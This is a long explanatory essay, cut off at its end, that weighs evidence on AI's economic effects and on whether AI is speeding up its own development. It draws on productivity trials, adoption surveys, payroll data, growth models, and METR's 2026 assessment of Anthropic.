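Benchmarks also understate ability because they must be cheap to run. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and it could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Repeating that hundreds of times would be too expensive, so benchmarks use smaller tasks. They also report an average, though sometimes only the best attempt matters. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one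 success in ten independent tries. The failed attempts only cost money if the proof checker Lean can pick out a correct proof, but they could do serious harm if the agent is issuing refunds.

The experiment was a single run with a simple app, and because Apple raised no objections, it did not show how the agent would handle a rejection. People can also disagree about what such tests show. Enthusiasts saw Carlini's compiler as months of expert work done in days, while critics saw something well below professional standard. Other open-world tests have gone worse. In early 2025, a Claude model playing Pokémon stayed stuck in one place for nearly 80 hours. Agents that have to work from what they see on a screen remain far weaker than those that work with text. CRUX planned to examine the automation of AI research in a later experiment.

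### What this does to the three positions

The doubling time that enthusiasts cite holds up under reanalysis. The 80 percent horizon also rose from under half an hour with Opus 4.5 to four hours with Mythos Preview, so greater dependability is possible. But enthusiasts cannot assume that an agent will do as many hours of a company's work as METR's chart shows. They also need to account for the poor results on judgment, because their forecast depends on AI that can direct research as well as carry it out.

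People who think present methods will fall short can point to the models' uneven performance. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as Marcus expected, and oddly, a system that can cope with a broken tool may stumble over a reworded request. However, calibration and rule-following have improved without a new kind of system. These tests don't show whether the remaining weaknesses come from the method or from what developers have chosen to train models to do.

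Benchmarks leave out qualities that a firm needs when it hands a job to AI, and this helps the case for slow absorption most. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor helped run the experiment that most challenges their view. They expect friction such as forms, certificates and compliance questions to slow AI down, but an agent got through these in less than an hour and then had to wait ten days for Apple.

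## How quickly does AI ability reach the economy?

Before AI can raise national output, workers have to finish tasks faster with it, firms have to use the time saved to make more products, and people have to use those products. Researchers have followed these steps most closely in software, where developers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do. AI use is also furthest advanced in software, so gains elsewhere are probably smaller so far.

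### Faster tasks

Early trials of AI coding tools were encouraging. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave a random subset of developers an assistant that suggests how to complete a line of code. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant increased completed tasks by 26 percent. The estimate is noisy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

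Researchers at METR got the opposite result with developers who knew their code well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

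METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. If a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 90 percent of the time on a quarter of them and nothing on the rest, the true saving is 22.5 percent. But the trial will measure no saving if the developer submits only the tasks AI doesn't speed up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

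Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one of misjudgment. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents' median estimates were a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. They also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved a different group of people and measured speed rather than value. Still, METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

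### More work from the same firm

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

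That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and with that of colleagues in the same month whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came with accumulated use. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose how much to use AI, and may use it more when they have more work.

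The company does not seem to have met its target by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by an estimated 44 percent in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimate was 12 percent and not statistically significant. This difference may partly explain the slowdown METR found, since the developers it studied worked on mature projects. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI and strongly encouraged it.

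Human reviewers soon could not keep up with the extra code. The volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. This partly supports the enthusiasts' view, because the company automated much of a human bottleneck within a year. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterward, but that is a crude measure of quality, and design problems can take years to appear.

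### From code to products people use

The economist Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested how much of that speed reaches users. The study took more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, who had adopted AI tools, and matched them with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

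| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think this is because each later stage still needs human effort, which extra code can hardly replace. They put the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other.

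A simplified version of their model shows how restrictive this is. Let output be (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the code that AI helps write, H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent, and making A infinite raises it by only 26 percent. But if AI doubled both A and what the later stages could handle, output would double. The elasticity is therefore a good guide only as long as people, rather than AI, do the checking and releasing.

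More app releases would add little to the economy if nobody used the apps. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, with sharp growth in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which could account for much of the benefit.

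### How many firms use AI

Large gains per user will add up to little if few firms use AI. The main American data series on adoption comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Employ America, 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI in September 2023, when the series began. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees.

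Part of that rise comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used answers to the old question to estimate that the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, had fallen to 11 percent, and took this as a sign of weak demand. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used the new question and put the same share at 32 percent between November 2025 and January 2026. Use cannot have tripled in a few weeks, so many firms must have been using AI in ways the old question didn't cover.

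Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different people and count lighter use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. In a Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of small-business owners used AI, but all the respondents had taken part in a Goldman Sachs business program (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Only 18 percent of the users had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

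Executives report few effects from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, draws on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to a summary by the Japanese technology site @IT, 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

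The executives expected somewhat more from 2026 to 2028. According to @IT, they forecast on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent over those three years, and the American executives forecast 2.3 percent. But 60 percent of the firms still expected no effect, so a minority of firms with high forecasts raised the average.

### Why AI revenue can rise without productivity

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than any measured benefit to their customers. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and annualized figures project a short period's sales over a full year. Even if both figures are right, the companies' combined revenue would equal less than half a percent of American GDP, and some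 of it comes from customers abroad.

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, while productivity measures how much they produce from their labor and other inputs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The spending may still have been worthwhile. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself by making that developer only about 6 percent more productive.

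Productivity can also rise while AI revenue falls. If competition cut the price of AI by 90 percent, its makers might earn less while their customers gained more. Rapidly growing revenue is good evidence that customers expect AI to be useful, but some of them may be experimenting or trying to keep up with rivals.

### Jobs for young workers

Payroll records offer a check that does not depend on what managers believe. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses from AI in records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the sample as a whole and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

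Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

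The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work is the cause instead. He told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also cites a New York Fed analysis that found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for remote work. They add that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was not just a post-pandemic correction.

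*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the updated paper, does not claim to show that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Earlier versions of the paper emphasized estimates that adjusted for changes in hiring at each firm, but according to the summary, these estimates have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. The update instead emphasizes the simpler gap, which is easier to check but rules out fewer alternative explanations.

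Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on the class of 2026. They used a monthly government survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. According to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, unemployment in this group averaged 7.3 percent from June to August, higher than the year before but within the normal range. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. They did find some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work.

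Both studies could be right. A graduate who would once have become a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the ADP figures for programming, but Fairlie and Wu count that person as employed. Their result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but it does not rule out a decline in the kinds of jobs graduates used to get.

### From saved costs to economic growth

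In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu approximates AI's effect on economy-wide total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labor and capital, by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. He took an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested savings of about 27 percent on labor costs, and because labor is only a little over half of total costs, the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

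The estimate depends heavily on the share of tasks. If that share were five times as large, at 23 percent, the ten-year gain would be 3.3 percent. That is about a third of a percentage point a year, more than half of the 0.6-point rise in productivity growth that accompanied the computer boom of the late 1990s. If the cost saving also doubled, AI would roughly match that boom. But 23 percent is more than the share of tasks Acemoglu thought AI could help with at all. Agents that can do long assignments make a larger share more plausible than it was in 2024, but firms would still have to find it profitable to use them.

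Acemoglu's formula could overestimate AI's economic effect, since Demirer and colleagues found that much of the gain from faster coding disappeared before the software was released. It could also greatly underestimate the effect, because it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Enthusiasts expect most of the growth to come from those two sources, so they can accept his arithmetic and still reject his conclusion.

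Official statistics may also leave out part of the gain, a problem that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major technology spends time on training and new procedures. This work is valuable, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit, and it assigns ten of them to redesigning its operations for a year. Measured output falls 10 percent, to 90. If the redesign then makes all 100 workers 15 percent more productive, measured output jumps 28 percent, to 115, although the lasting gain is 15 percent.

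The J-curve describes how measured productivity can fall at first while firms redesign their work around a new technology. This is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed. It gives less reason for optimism, because money spent on a redesign that never works also lowers measured productivity at first. Electrification raised productivity after a long delay, but other slow starts may not end the same way.

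Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal without transforming economic growth by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the abstract of the accompanying paper, the median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5 percent in 2030, compared with typical government and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI would run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots would do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was only 3.5 percent.

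An enthusiast could reasonably object that such machines should change the economy by more than one percentage point a year. Some of the economists pointed to the time it takes to build power plants and data centers, and to the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. They were also quite uncertain, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050 in the rapid scenario. The median is therefore weaker evidence against the enthusiasts than it first appears, especially since the economists have never seen machines like these and have little experience to draw on.

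### A slow technology or a fast one seen early

These data cannot yet show whether AI will always spread slowly or will spread quickly but has only just started. Most of them also describe older systems. METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, the four-country survey ended in January 2026, and the pull-request data stopped in April. None covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

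Newer data might not settle the question at once. Suppose AI raises the level of productivity by 0.1 percent in the first year. In one scenario, it adds another 0.1 percent every year after that. In the other, the total effect doubles each year. By the fourth year the totals are 0.4 and 0.8 percent, and the difference in that year's growth is only 0.3 percentage points. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. By the sixth year the totals are 0.6 and 3.2 percent, and the difference in growth is 1.5 points, which would be much harder to miss.

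## Can AI speed up its own development?

If AI greatly sped up AI research, better systems would arrive sooner than past trends suggest, and the economic figures could change quickly. Few people still doubt that AI helps with this research, but enthusiasts and skeptics disagree about how much faster it makes the work and whether each gain brings the next one sooner.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" tends to blur these questions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid it and ask when AI would cause "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed supply of human researchers and chips. Two of the economists explained in a note for METR (2026) that they avoid the phrase because people use it to mean different things. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for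 feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic uses it for development that needs no humans.

Fully automating AI research would not guarantee faster progress. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Progress could also speed up a great deal while people still do the research, with AI as an assistant.

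### When progress feeds on itself

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company can reach the same level of ability with half the computing power. Let S stand for research effort. A common model from the economics of innovation relates the two:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) · S^k

The exponent k measures how much extra effort helps. If k is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, but a lower k means a smaller gain because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, S^k / A^b. With a fixed research staff and a positive b, growth slows as the software gets better, which is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

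If AI supplies the research effort, so that S rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(k−b). Progress accelerates if k is greater than b and slows if k is smaller. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

If k = 1 and b = 0.8, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about three and a half, and A becomes infinite in under eight years. Real software can't improve infinitely, so the model must stop being accurate before then. If b is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes 15 percent more time than the last, and the tenth takes 42 months.

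A modest difference in b therefore has large consequences. Researchers can't observe b directly, but they can estimate the ratio k/b. When software has improved at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (S). Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has tripled every year and that research effort has grown about as fast. That puts the ratio at about 1, on the border between the two cases. But they also list estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year, which would make the ratio 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3), well inside the accelerating case.

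### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, better software leads directly to more research. In practice, AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments, time for the experiments to finish, and data to learn from. They would also have to wait for people if people still did any part of the work.

Suppose AI does 80 percent of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days would then take 28, with 8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest, so research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research could never go more than five times as fast.

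Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Anthropic says it has met a textbook example, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An October study of Anthropic's operations found that agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, Business Today reports in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. In some teams, reading everything that interactive Claude sessions produce could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

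The speedup is limited to fivefold only while people still do the remaining 20 percent of the work. The software company in the previous section handed much of its code review to AI within a year, and each handover like this raises the limit. Amdahl's law is therefore more useful for estimating the current maximum speed of research than the eventual one.

Computing power may be a harder limit to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher could run a thousandth as many experiments. But better researchers might choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor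 can replace computing power and got inconclusive results.

Some software improvements also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, further software improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips.

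Data could be a limit too. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, arduous contact with the real world. This extends Narayanan and Kapoor's point about serious mistakes to self-improvement. Both arguments are weakest when applied to AI research itself.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad abilities, which are useful across the economy. Only narrow abilities need to improve for AI to keep speeding up its own development. AI could therefore get better and better at optimizing its own training while remaining mediocre at management. They expect such an acceleration to produce breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields, a pattern already somewhat visible in late 2026.

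Even a narrow acceleration could be brief. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, for example, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot may strip the lower branches quickly, but its early pace is a poor guide to how it will manage the upper ones. Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao, among others, have observed that agents so far pick only low-hanging fruit.

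### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its software, and that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures research progress. Demirer and colleagues found that far more code on GitHub can lead to only a few more releases.

The company's R&D Automation Index, published in September, is more informative. It rates each kind of research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*:

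| Level | Who does the work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI | — |
| AL3 | AI does large parts under close human direction | More than 90 percent at this level or above |
| AL4 | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26 percent |
| AL5 | AI works without any person involved | None |

In February, less than 1 percent of the work was at AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. Models may be too generous when they rate the contribution of similar models, and the records may not show how much a supervisor had to correct.

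The index also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude had taken over 26 percent of the work, done it instantly and changed nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up the tasks it shares with people, but the index does not show by how much.

Anthropic has tried to answer that question by asking its staff. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, researchers reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. By October, some employees claimed in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast. There is good reason to distrust such answers, because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR raised the same problem with surveys in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It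 also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Other results bear on whether AI can do more than write code. Anthropic reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in a benchmark called CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. It also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. This is some evidence of research taste, but picking the better next step is easier than planning a whole project, and Anthropic designed the comparison.

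OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help may still be useful, and the claim is compatible with OpenAI's October figures on unassisted work. But such a system is far from being able to run a research program.

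OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. The median researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February and about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart from the company's September report that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. At the August rate, that would be roughly $150,000 over a working year. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that the company considers the agents valuable, but it does not measure the results of the research.

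Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures and choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. But Anthropic also reported an unflattering result in September, when it said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

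### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. This was a more dramatic result than Anthropic's own. METR had spent August 12 to October 29 examining the company's training data, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing staff.

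METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark results, it estimated 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia, this estimate is higher than a figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development, though it considered that share very uncertain. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, but METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI might soon become more important.

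The report is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, because METR, an outside organization, saw material that the public can't. Its weakness is that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Before METR had reached any conclusions, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and other work.

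The index may also exaggerate how much the models have improved overall, because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make a return to normal look like a speedup. Some acceleration is therefore more certain than the doubling, and the share that AI caused is the least certain.

### Agents attempt two research papers

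Anthropic's researchers still choose the questions and decide what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do both. Their study is part of the CRUX project, whose researchers had earlier told an agent to publish an iPhone app.

In one experiment, AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analyzing tables has changed in character. Because neither paper was public, the agents could not look up the answers. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful chips and the open web. The original authors then graded the results as conference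 reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

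But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change, failed, and concluded that no such method could work.

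AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the same faults as the human experts. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. However, they did not fake success, and they dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

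Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent found a better real-world dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They say this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the results. Such a bias probably does not explain scores this low, but it could have influenced their choice of questions and their explanation for the agents' failure. Some of their co-authors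 blame faulty reasoning more than a lack of creativity. To limit the problem, the team included people with other views and recorded twelve collaborators' predictions in advance. The median prediction gave the agents a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The study also did not cover the best models. Anthropic had deliberately limited its stronger model, Fable 5, in advanced AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out later.

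Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several such cases. In one, by Wen and colleagues, several agents worked in parallel on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents reportedly outperformed human researchers who had limited time. In another case, agents beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. So AI can already make some discoveries about AI, at least when someone has defined a score for it to improve.

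Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from such questions. If most of it does, the failures in the two papers may hardly slow the companies down. They might also use AI reviewers to train better judgment into their models. But because both papers were bad, the experiment could not show whether the AI reviewers can recognize good research or simply reject everything.

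### How strong is the feedback?

AI could double the pace of its own development even if each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Suppose every 1 percent improvement in AI software lets AI contribute another 0.5 percent. That leads to a further 0.25 percent, then 0.125 percent, and so on. The total approaches 2 percent, so AI eventually doubles the pace of progress, and then the acceleration stops. If each round added at least as much as the one before, the total would have no limit.

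Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate which case applies. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling software efficiency corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points. If k/b is 1, a gain of that size must also double research effort for progress to keep its pace without more people or chips, which means roughly 15 percent more effort per point.

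They then compared this threshold with what staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, each point has added about 9 percent to their productivity. They think fourfold is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

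In the simple model, their figures mean that each 1 percent improvement leads to another 0.56 percent. Over time this would multiply the pace by about 2.3, close to METR's later estimate for Anthropic. The match may be partly luck, because METR measured overall ability, which also depends on computing power, and because the pace in the simple model would take time to rise that far. Still, the doubling METR found could happen without a runaway process.

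Different assumptions would strengthen or reverse this conclusion. If researchers have become only twice as productive, each point has added about 4 percent, far below the threshold. But if the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added about 19 percent, above the threshold. And if software efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the average gain of 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge most of this uncertainty. They think the return to each point has been increasing, and in their METR note two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

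Ramez Naam doubts that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In September he interpreted OpenAI's results on its staff's real research tasks as showing no improvement, and his criticism of benchmarks also applies to METR's estimate for Anthropic. But OpenAI's agents had become much better at longer tasks by October, which weakens his evidence for a plateau.

Amodei's claim that progress had become "drastically faster" since the summer now has some outside support, at least for his own company. In the spring, Todd still judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The AI Futures Project expects the gains to keep compounding as AI takes over more of the coding. METR's figure lies between the multipliers *AI 2027* gave for early 2026 (1.5) and January 2027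 (3), though the scenario counts only progress in training methods.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project have the stronger case that AI research is speeding up. They also claim that the speedup will reinforce itself. That depends on the most recent gains being much larger than the average, which the public evidence is too limited to show. It also depends on AI acquiring the judgment that the CRUX agents lacked, or on companies making enough progress without it.

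Money could strengthen the feedback even if software alone is not enough. More capable models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for the chips needed to make the next models more capable. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Such growth is hard to sustain, because spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever and data centers need land, power and permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects.

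## How observers have changed their estimates

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before was one of many results since 2022 that could have changed someone's mind about the pace of AI. How far a result should move a person depends on how probable that person thought rapid change was beforehand, and on how much better one view predicted the result than its rival did. A standard rule of probability combines the two:

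odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

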